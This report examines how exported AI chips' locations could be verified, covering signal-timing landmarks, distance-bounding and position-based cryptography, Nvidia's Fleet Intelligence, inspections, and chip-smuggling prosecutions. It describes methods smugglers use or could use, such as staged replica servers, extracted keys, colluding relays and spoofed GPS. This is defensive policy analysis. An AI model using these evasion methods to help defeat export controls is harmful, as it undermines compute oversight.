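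### What several landmarks add

One landmark in Singapore is enough to show that a chip in Johor is not in China. Showing that the chip is in a particular place takes more landmarks. Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

Landmarks on all sides of the claimed location offer much stronger protection than the same number on one side. If you stand inside a triangle with a landmark at each corner, walking in any direction takes you farther from at least one corner. A chip that isn't at its claimed location is therefore too far from at least one landmark. Its reply to that landmark takes longer than a reply from the claimed location would need, and delaying its other replies doesn't help. *Secure positioning in wireless networks* (Capkun and Hubaux, 2006) presents Verifiable Multilateration, a positioning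 method based on several distance measurements, and tests it in simulations.

If all the landmarks are south of the chip, their circles may overlap in a long strip that extends north across a border. This is a problem for sites near China where a landmark to the north would have to be on the Chinese side. IAPS warns that Chinese agents could physically access a landmark there and tamper with it.

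### Taking the signature out of the timed exchange

Cryptographers faced the problem of uncertain processing time long before anyone proposed to track AI chips. Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, first presented in 1993, time only a step that takes almost no computation. In terms of a chip and a landmark, their method works as follows:

1. The chip picks a secret string of random bits and commits to it, which is like handing over a sealed envelope.
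2. The landmark sends one random bit. The chip immediately combines it with the next secret bit and returns the result, and the landmark times the reply.
3. They repeat this for every bit in the string.
4. With the timing over, the chip opens the envelope and signs a record of the whole exchange.

A computer in Johor answering in place of a distant chip would not have the secret bits in time, so it would have a one-in-two chance of answering each round correctly. Its chance of passing 20 rounds would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The slow signature no longer affects the measured distance, because it comes after the timing has ended.

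Combining two bits takes a tiny fraction of a millisecond, so this approach could in principle remove the 500 km of uncertainty from the earlier example. But it works best over a dedicated connection that carries single bits with no other processing. An AI chip is inside a server, behind a network card, a firewall and many routers, which would still add delay to each of the 20 rounds over the Internet. The chip's maker would also have to provide a fast way for the chip to respond. The gain would matter most near borders, where a landmark could be in the same city as the chip.

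### The impossibility theorem and the secret key

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proves that no protocol lets a group of verifiers securely confirm a device's location if several cheats work together. This holds even when none of the cheats is at the claimed point and the verifiers have unlimited computing power. The theorem applies when the device shares no secret with the verifiers beforehand, so its position is its only credential.

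The proof is an explicit attack. In a simplified version on a straight line, two verifiers are 300 km apart, the device's claimed location is midway between them, signals travel at 300 km per millisecond, and computation takes no time. The cheats put one accomplice 30 km west of the midpoint and another 30 km east.

- At 0 ms the western verifier sends a message.
- At 0.4 ms the message reaches the western accomplice, who forwards a copy to the eastern one. An honest device at the midpoint would receive it at 0.5 ms.
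- At 0.6 ms the copy arrives in the east, and the western accomplice has waited until then. Both now compute the answer that the honest device would have given, 0.1 ms late.
- At 1.0 ms their answers reach the two verifiers. Each accomplice is 30 km closer to a verifier than the midpoint is, and this makes up exactly for the 0.1 ms.

The honest device's answers would also have arrived at 1.0 ms, so the verifiers see no difference. Chandran and colleagues extend the attack to three dimensions by placing an accomplice on the line between each verifier and the claimed point, with all the accomplices at the same distance from that point.

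The attack works because the accomplices can do everything that the honest device can do. But if the device is an AI chip that holds a secret key, only that chip can sign a challenge. Accomplices around Johor could share every message they received, but they would still have to send the challenge to the chip in Shenzhen and get the signature back. That round trip would again take at least 17 ms, however many accomplices there were. The paper notes that verifiers can avoid the attack this way, by giving each device tamper-proof hardware that contains a secret and that nobody can clone.

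Signal timing locates the key, so it locates the chip only if the key cannot be extracted from the chip. A smuggler who copied the key would not need the geometry in the theorem, because an ordinary computer in Johor could use the copy to pass every test.

Chandran and colleagues also found a way to verify position without a secret key, by assuming instead that cheaters can store only a limited amount of data. The verifiers broadcast more random data than that, timed so that a long stream from one side meets a short code from the other at the claimed point. Only someone at that point can combine the two in time. The method also assumes that the broadcasts travel at the speed of radio waves, much faster than data travels over ordinary Internet connections. Proposals for AI chips rely on a secret key instead.

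### What has to be true for the proof to hold

The formula is only as reliable as the conditions behind it, and a location check on an AI chip depends on these:

- *The key exists only in that chip.* O'Gara and colleagues make it a requirement that owners cannot read the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract it, and propose identifying chips by small physical differences between them.
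- *The landmark times the signed reply itself.* A graphics chip generally cannot run the exchange alone, so the server's central processor passes the messages on. If the landmark timed a simple reply from that processor and collected the chip's signature afterward, a processor in Johor could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.
- *The landmarks are honest.* An intruder who controls one can make it report false times. IAPS cites a 2021 study in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted a position by about 700 km. Methods such as *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) tolerate some dishonest landmarks by combining the results of many. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries, but that also puts more of them within an adversary's reach.
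- *The assumed speed and minimum signing time are correct.* If a firmware update made signing faster and nobody revised the figure, the landmark would subtract too much and underestimate the distance.
- *The chip has power and a connection.* Firewalls usually block outside requests of this kind, so the owner has to let them through. A data center that is deliberately cut off from the Internet can't take part at all, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to the Act's alternatives for such sites, including on-site audits.

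If the key has leaked or a landmark reports false data, a chip in China can pass the test. A chip with no connection fails even if its owner is honest, which is a nuisance but doesn't hide a diversion. Experiments are needed to show how well Nvidia's chips keep the key secret.

### Satellite positioning and network addresses

Satellite positioning is an alternative that is accurate to between 3 and 100 meters in most cases. But a GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and then reports it, so the verifier has to trust both the signals and the report. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of their origin. IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake them for about $200, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the signals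 also often fail to get through data center walls.

Looking up a chip's network address is even easier, but the evidence is much weaker. The lookup shows where records place an Internet connection, and an owner can route traffic through a connection somewhere else. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) judges such lookups unsuitable for authentication because they can be spoofed this way. An address can still support other evidence. For example, if it belongs to a Chinese network while the owner claims to be in Johor, investigators have reason to ask questions.

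O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding satellite navigation services near borders, where timing evidence is weakest. These services would need better protection against fakes, such as the authenticated signals of Europe's Galileo system. The owner would have to install an antenna, and probably a secure clock near the chip to prevent anyone from replaying recorded signals. The signals would show only the antenna's location, so the verifier would still need evidence that the chip was in the same building. A short timed exchange between the antenna and the chip could provide it.

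## Tests and deployed systems: location checks on Nvidia chips

Engineers have tried the timing method on Nvidia chips, but few details are public. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but "rudimentary" prototype for the H100, an AI chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund mentions several working prototypes on the same chip. Neither source names the builders or reports how many chips and landmarks they used, how large the errors were, or whether anyone tried to defeat the check. Nobody appears to have published an independent test on a large number of chips.

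A prototype's success is unsurprising, because the H100 can already sign a challenge and a landmark needs only a clock to time the reply. Officials would need to know how long the chip takes to sign and how much that time varies, because any uncertainty means the chip could be farther away. They would also need a test in which people with money and physical access to the chips tried to make a distant chip pass the location check.

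### Measurements on a cloud server

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports more detailed results for one cloud server with Nvidia's B200, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation. The researchers timed messages between the server and computers at known places, then compared the times with the server's true location and with 11 false ones around the world. Using 30 computers, they could place the server only within 3,168 km of the best-placed one. This ruled out 9 of the false locations, but a circle of that size around Singapore would include Shenzhen. Computers closer to the server would allow a tighter limit, with no change to the chip.

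The researchers also report timings from 169 computers, one of which gave a round trip too short to be physically possible from its registered location. They attribute this to an error in the operator's records, and their method discarded the measurement because it disagreed with the others. An official network would need a similar safeguard, because a landmark with the wrong recorded location could cause a chip that is where it should be to fail the check, or a diverted one to pass.

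The researchers checked false locations against real measurements, but nobody moved the server or tried to disguise where it was. They also timed the server's replies rather than a signature from the GPU itself, so the timing alone would not expose a stand-in server.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

The system Nvidia has deployed began as a maintenance tool. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centers keep their GPUs running, and made it generally available for free in May 2026. The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server with GPUs. According to Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026), the agent records each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory, workload level and errors. It also records the state of the server's processor, disks, network and software. It sends these readings to an Nvidia cloud service, where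 the owner can view them on a dashboard.

Nvidia describes the agent as *read-only*, meaning it takes readings but does not change the server's settings. In the December announcement, Nvidia said that the software cannot modify how the GPUs are configured or how they operate. If that is accurate, nobody can use the agent to shut a chip down. But being read-only does not limit what Nvidia can learn from the readings. For example, a record of power use and workload can reveal when a company is running a large job. Nvidia also says that it will gather anonymous data about faults from all installations to help predict failures.

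Outsiders can check some of this. Nvidia has published the agent's source code under a license that lets anyone change and reuse it, and an owner can have the agent write its readings to a local file to see what it would send. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, relays a claim that the whole platform is open source, but Nvidia itself promises this only for the agent. The agent's code does not show what Nvidia's cloud service does with the data or what is in the chip's firmware or circuits.

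Open code can also make enforcement harder, because a dishonest owner could run an altered agent that sends false readings. Nvidia describes chip signatures only for the identity check, so an altered temperature reading or location label might go unnoticed.

### Where the location comes from

Nvidia's public documentation supports a much weaker description of Fleet Intelligence than the one in press reports, which say the software pinpoints each GPU. The dashboard sorts machines into *compute zones*, which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as groups of machines in similar locations, such as a data center, a state or a country. In that version, the owner created the zones and assigned machines to them. Since version 1.4.2, the owner has instead given the agent a zone name when enrolling a machine, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* page. Machines enrolled without a zone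 name appear as "Unassigned".

A zone name is therefore the owner's statement, and someone who moved a server to Shenzhen could still enroll it under "Johor". The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list other location fields but do not explain how the service fills them in. It could use the zone name, the server's network address or a timing measurement. The agent's *Architecture* page, which sets out what the agent reads and sends, does not describe a timing step.

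Timing may still be part of the service. In December 2025, Reuters' sources described an Nvidia feature that would estimate a chip's country from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing such a method, and that it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. But Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location in government audits, as TecnoAndroid pointed out after the announcement of 30 November. A signed and timed reply is hard for an owner to fake, so it is much stronger evidence of location than a zone name, whose accuracy depends on the person who typed it.

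### Which chips can prove their identity

Fleet Intelligence can monitor some chips that it can't securely identify. It supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and a later update added data-center chips from the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations. But in May 2026 Nvidia limited attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity and state, to Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That excludes the H100 and the H200, the Hopper chip that the US government has licensed for sale to China. For those chips, an auditor using Fleet Intelligence has to rely on an unsigned serial number reported by software. The H100 prototypes relied on that chip's ability to authenticate itself, so the limit comes from the service, not the chip.

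On the newer chips, the check runs once a day or when the owner asks for it. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia, and the agent sends them to a separate Nvidia service. That service compares them with reference values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail.

Passing the check is good evidence that the chip is genuine and runs firmware Nvidia approved. It is less useful to a buyer who distrusts Nvidia, because Nvidia issues the certificates, supplies the reference values and decides the result. If Nvidia had put a hidden function into its approved firmware, the chip would still pass.

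Owners can also request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. An auditor can use the signature to confirm that nobody edited the report afterward, but not that its entries are correct. Before version 1.3, for instance, the dashboard showed duplicate serial numbers for some GB200 Blackwell chips.

### Coverage and cost

On 30 November 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs by Nvidia's count, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small share of the chips in use. Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and the US government has approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies alone. The published figure does not show how many of the covered GPUs are outside the United States, or how many are new enough for attestation.

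Until now, taking part has been optional for most owners. Jacobs argued that an optional tool was unlikely to do much to control smuggling, because operators could decline it. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds will probably increase the number of chips covered, but it will still miss chips that smugglers never enroll.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a timing system. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates by Brass and Aarne, whose report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy set out the timing method. Brass and Aarne put firmware development at under $1 million and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million chips, the network would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. These chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so the network's cost per chip would be small by comparison even if the estimate were ten times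 too low.

The estimates cover only equipment and software, and staff may cost more. When a chip fails the check, someone has to contact the owner, examine the explanation and sometimes visit the site. Frequent false alarms could therefore make a system expensive to run even if it is cheap to build.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's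 Doubts* (2026).

Foster's account has weaknesses as evidence. He supports the bill, he said that Nvidia never put the answer in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for comment. But other evidence supports his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and two weeks after Foster's interview appeared, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the location of their chips. The company would now find it hard to claim that such verification is impossible.

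The association's word "untested" is better supported. Nvidia's engineers may well be able to build a location check, but that does not show how often the check would wrongly fail an honest owner in Jakarta or São Paulo. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues asked how accurate the method could be in different regions, how to keep false alarms low, and whether it could handle millions of chips. They also asked how to protect the landmarks from attackers who flood them with traffic, which could make thousands of honest chips miss their deadlines at once. The small tests on record do not answer these questions.

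In an earlier letter, trade associations demanded that the technology be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. The Center is right that no laboratory test can reproduce a worldwide network, but Nvidia could run a smaller trial. It could test timing checks on some of the 100,000 GPUs already in Fleet Intelligence, at sites whose locations it has confirmed in person, and publish the error rates by country. It could also pay an outside team to try to fake the chips' locations. The trial would not need an act of Congress, and the Chip Security Act gives Commerce about a year before the requirement applies, which might be enough time to run it.

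Some of the opposition may concern what comes after location checks. Foster also said he planned a stricter bill, under which advanced GPUs would need a license to operate and a system would verify the license before a chip could connect. Unlike a location check, such a system could keep a chip from working. Buyers might reasonably ask whether accepting location checks is the first step toward licensing.

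### What a stolen key would change

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial secure hardware. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence of a chip's identity but not proof, and a fast reply may show where a copy of the key is rather than where the chip is. Tee and Happel describe key extraction from AI chips only as a possibility.

The damage would depend on which key leaked. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler who wanted to hide 1,000 chips would have to extract 1,000 keys, perhaps damaging some of the chips. The location check could then still meet Avellar and Grunewald's standard, which is whether a mechanism makes evasion more costly. A leak of the keys the maker uses to vouch for its chips would be far worse, because the thief might be able to create fake identities that the verifier would accept.

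Tee and Happel also tested their alternative to keys, which recognizes each chip by its physical characteristics. They report that it re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. The result is promising, but it is much easier to tell apart a few chips than a million, and a chip's characteristics could drift as it ages.

Another option is to protect the key better. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to build stronger safeguards into AI hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that physically protecting the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips. To reveal less about the owner, the proposal would also let the chip contact the landmark, time the reply itself, and report only that it was in a permitted area. This could ease a buyer's worry about disclosing where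 its data centers are, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's clock as well as its key.

### Chips in transit, in storage or offline

None of these checks works until a chip is installed, powered and connected to a network. Smugglers can also take chips most easily before installation, because the chips are already in boxes and no data center has to explain why they are missing.

Fleet Intelligence also shows a machine on its dashboard only after the owner enrolls it, so a server stolen on the way to Malaysia would never show up as missing. To notice the theft, someone would have to compare the enrolled chips with a list of the chips Nvidia had shipped, and set a deadline for each chip to reply. Nvidia could assemble much of that list from its own sales records and those of the server builders. The registry that Commerce may create under the Chip Security Act could also serve as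 the list.

Chips that have already enrolled are easier to follow. The dashboard shows when each machine last made contact and the share of machines online over the past 10 days. Owners can have long-absent machines removed automatically, but the system records the removals and still lists the machines in inventory reports. The system keeps data for 365 days by default, so an auditor who visits less than once a year could find that the early history of a missing chip is gone.

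A chip that stops replying has not necessarily moved. An administrator can stop the agent for routine maintenance, and the software can fail. In early versions, a single undetected GPU could prevent the agent from sending the initial record for its whole server, and a frozen driver could also stop the agent from sending data. Chips also wear out. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. That rate is rough because it is based on only about five replacements a year, but at that rate, about 4,500 of every million chips would be replaced each year.

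Suppose that smugglers also diverted 2,000 of the million chips in the same year, and that all 2,000 went silent. Only 31 percent of the 6,500 silent chips would then be diverted ones. Counting chips in storage and servers with network trouble would lower the share further. An official therefore couldn't treat silence as proof of smuggling, but ignoring silent chips would mean missing all 2,000 diverted ones.

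The way chips stop replying can help an official decide where to look first. A GPU that reported memory errors for a week before it stopped replying has probably failed. If 500 healthy GPUs at a new customer's site stop replying on the same night, the cause could be a power cut, but if they are still offline after a few days, the official has good reason to send an inspector. The inspector can ask to see the chips or, if the owner no longer has them, the repair and disposal records. An owner who can produce neither is under much stronger suspicion than one whose chips have only stopped replying.

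## The record of inspections, audits and smuggling cases

Officials need documents, a visit or a camera to trace a chip that has stopped responding or that nobody connected. Companies and governments already use these methods, and smugglers have evaded some of them. Most of what the public knows about this comes from criminal cases, so it covers only the schemes that investigators discovered.

### Documents, visits, video and return requests

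Avellar and Grunewald compared ways of checking a chip's location and rated each one for its effectiveness and for how much access it requires.

| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Follows a sample of chips through the sales and shipping papers | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Visits the data center and compares its chips with an inventory | High | Invasive |
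| Remote video inspection | Watches the chips through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup |
| Video walkthrough | Directs an employee who carries a camera through the building | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Tells the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal timing | Times the chip's reply to a landmark server | High | Not invasive |

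The two researchers say the ratings are their judgments, not measurements. "High" means they think even a well-funded buyer with links to a government would find the method difficult to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated smuggler could get around it.

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends an inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks. The inspector picks chips at random, reads their serial numbers and checks that the machines work. A company can forge serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the inspector confirm some of them by attestation, in which the chip sends a signed reply. The inspector would also have to make sure that the reply came from the machine in the room and not from a chip elsewhere. Even without an inventory, an inspector can see whether the building is too small to hold the chips the company has bought, which would be a reason to investigate.

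Inspecting by video is cheaper than travelling to the site, but video is easier to fake now that software can generate convincing footage in real time. For fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald recommend devices that can prove their identity, each placed in view of another that would record any tampering. In a walkthrough, the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as asking the employee to hold up a code. This helps to show that the video is live, but not that the server in it is genuine.

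In a return request, BIS would name a chip by its serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine the chip and send it back. Data centers already swap out failed chips, so losing one for a few days should not be very burdensome, and BIS could lend a replacement. The method requires a central registry of who owns which chip, and these offices would need secure storage and people who can recognize a replica. Nobody has tried it on exported chips. The deadline also has to be shorter than the time it takes to bring a chip back from China, and 48 hours may be too long. To reduce that risk, Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier.

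### What a random sample can find

Inspectors rarely have time to check every chip, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a large diversion. Suppose a company should have 10,000 chips but 100 are missing. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each missing chip has a 97 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 100 are left out is about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5 percent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing.

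The sample does not have to grow with the number of chips. If 1 percent of a million chips were missing, 300 checks would find at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time.

Replicas make missing chips harder to detect. If the owner has replaced 90 of the 100 missing chips with replicas good enough to convince the inspector, only 10 can be noticed. The chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls to 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent. To get back to 95 percent, the inspector would have to check about 2,600 chips. If the owner had replaced all 100, no sample would be large enough, and the inspector would need a better test of each chip.

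A gap does not prove diversion either, because the missing chip may have been replaced. At the replacement rate from the American supercomputing center, about 45 of the 10,000 chips would be replaced in a year. If the owner left all 45 on the inventory, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about three times in four. Unless honest owners kept their repair records up to date, inspectors would spend much of their time on innocent gaps.

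### Who may inspect abroad

BIS checks foreign buyers through *end-use checks*, which are visits before an export license is granted or after the goods have arrived. BIS recorded 2,988 of them in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year across all controlled products worldwide, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* gives the same yearly figure and adds that BIS has a single officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That officer's territory includes four of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026. Grunewald thinks BIS probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips.

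Congress has provided money to hire more of these officers, and the Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. But BIS may not know how many people it needs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

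Funding alone does not get American officials into a data center in another country. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and its officers arrange the visit through the US embassy and the host government. The host government can refuse or delay the visit, and a company with advance notice can prepare for it.

BIS rates a check "unverified" when the officer cannot complete it, for example because a door is locked, the owner will not cooperate or the company is not at its address. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, BIS rated 38 unfavorable, meaning that there were signs of a violation, and 94 unverified. BIS told the auditors that nearly 20 percent of these checks had unfavorable outcomes and that this showed the checks were effective. That figure is right only if it includes the unverified checks, in which the officer did not find out what had happened to the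 goods.

When a check fails, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which brings extra restrictions and scrutiny. It did so after only 8 of 65 unverified checks in fiscal year 2023 and none of 29 in 2022.

BIS carried out or planned 174 checks after delivery in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, up from 62 two years earlier, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). That is about one check for every 10,000 exports. The ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are harmless goods that BIS has no reason to inspect.

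The auditors also found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS selected in China and Hong Kong over five years were still open in its records, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Most of the others had taken place, but staff had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. As a result, in 13 cases BIS failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on an internal watch list, which triggers closer screening of their future license applications. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth only $1.75 million in total, so the missed checks did not involve whole data centers. But an agency that loses track of its own visits would struggle to run surprise inspections for AI chips.

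### Private auditors and who would pay them

Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit private companies to make most of the visits. Importers of certain goods, including AI chips, would have to hire one of these auditors. Accounting firms, product inspection companies and manufacturers could apply. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize an auditor that did not carry out its plan. Running the program would take an estimated 6 to 14 BIS employees.

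By his estimate, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The estimate assumes that auditors visit large sites more often than small ones. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price.

That works out to about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low if the auditor has to travel abroad and write a report. Grunewald calls the estimate an upper bound, because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. Even if inspections cost ten times as much, the total would be tiny compared with the value of the chips. The detection rate is more doubtful, because an auditor who counts servers would notice an empty rack but might mistake a replica for a real server.

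Auditors would also have a conflict of interest, because the importer would choose and pay them, and an auditor with a reputation for finding missing chips might lose customers. Regulators supervise financial auditors because they have the same conflict. BIS would have to make losing accreditation worse for an auditor than losing a client. It could also repeat a few inspections itself without telling the auditor which ones.

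### The Super Micro case

The US government claimed in November 2026 that it had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The largest of these cases to become public is also the most informative about inspections.

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro, the American server builder. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and to pose as the final user. Prosecutors have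 not given a total for the servers that reached China, but they allege that at least $510 million worth did in a few weeks of spring 2025.

The document check failed when the manufacturer approved the sales based on false records. The manufacturer also sent auditors to see the servers. Prosecutors allege that the real servers were in China by then and that the defendants had set out thousands of non-working replicas. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports an allegation that one auditor never did the audit, and that Sun supplied photographs and videos of the replicas while the auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for.

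The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a visit by the Commerce Department. Sun helped stage them in December 2025 and made false statements to the inspecting officer, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say in its announcement whether the officer was fooled. Prosecutors published surveillance camera images of the preparations but did not explain what first led investigators to the buyer.

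Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw pleaded not guilty, with a trial set for 2 November, and Chang was a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The article also reports that the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself, and the company says the men's alleged conduct broke its rules.

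If the allegations are true, they weaken the case for rating on-site inspections highly, though mainly when the inspections are careless. The replicas could not run, so an inspector who picked a few machines and insisted on switching them on would have exposed them. The warehouse should also have raised questions, because AI servers lose value as newer models appear and a company needs a good reason to keep thousands of them in storage. Avellar and Grunewald add that inspectors should check the identity of everyone who accompanies them, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

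### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, which US authorities announced in December 2025, led to guilty pleas for smuggling from Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global. From October 2024 to May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

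A basic check on the customer should have stopped the sales. Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but it was inactive until he began buying chips, and it operated from a vacant office suite. The US attorney called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources," as quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). More than $50 million in funding came from China. The supplier was in North Carolina and the buyer in Texas, so the sale appeared to be domestic and to need no export license. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without one. The export papers then falsely described the goods.

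Ordinary police work broke up the wider network. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. In May an undercover agent watched workers put false labels on chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment there the next day. A timing check could not have caught these chips, because they were still in boxes.

Prosecutors had not proved the allegations involving the warehouse when they announced them. They accused Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, of directing the relabeling. They also accused Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, of recruiting people to inspect the mislabeled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and of telling them not to mention China.

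In September 2026 a grand jury indicted Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, over hardware worth more than $300 million. He allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had shipping companies send the servers on to China. Prosecutors cite bank records and emails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). In one email, an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers in a shipment had gone to China. The packing list for that shipment correctly showed that the servers had left for Kuala Lumpur, so a check of the American export papers would have found nothing wrong. Lui had not publicly answered the allegations when the newspaper reported his arrest.

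### The Taiwanese indictments of August 2026

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over the illegal export to China of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. The servers allegedly passed through a Taiwanese trading firm on a list of approved buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If so, the approval check failed. Sellers ask approved buyers fewer questions, which saves work but also makes a place on the list valuable to smugglers.

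It is unclear from public reports what exposed this scheme. Taiwanese investigators had searched the homes of six people and, by some accounts, Super Micro offices. The company denied that its offices had been raided and said it had cooperated and given investigators access to employees' computers. Shortly before the indictments, it confirmed that it had fired several employees after an internal investigation. The charges against the nine defendants have not been proved.

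### Megaspeed and the problem of counting

Megaspeed International, a Singaporean cloud company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect that it diverted some of them to China, but had disclosed no charges when they described their investigation in November 2026. They opened the investigation in 2024, after the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS officers visited it with Singaporean police and questioned its chief executive, Alice Huang.

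This inspection did not settle the matter, even though the host government fully supported it. One difficulty, according to Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, is that the chips Megaspeed bought "did not even enter Singapore" because their route only passed through on the way to other countries (The Korea Times, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*). Inspectors visiting the head office could therefore get records and interviews but could not see the chips there.

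Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its servers. Wong said that Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so prosecutors there need a violation of local law. They also relied on local law in a separate case over 917 servers, charging an executive whose companies allegedly had reason to believe that the servers were linked to a crime by the seller, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

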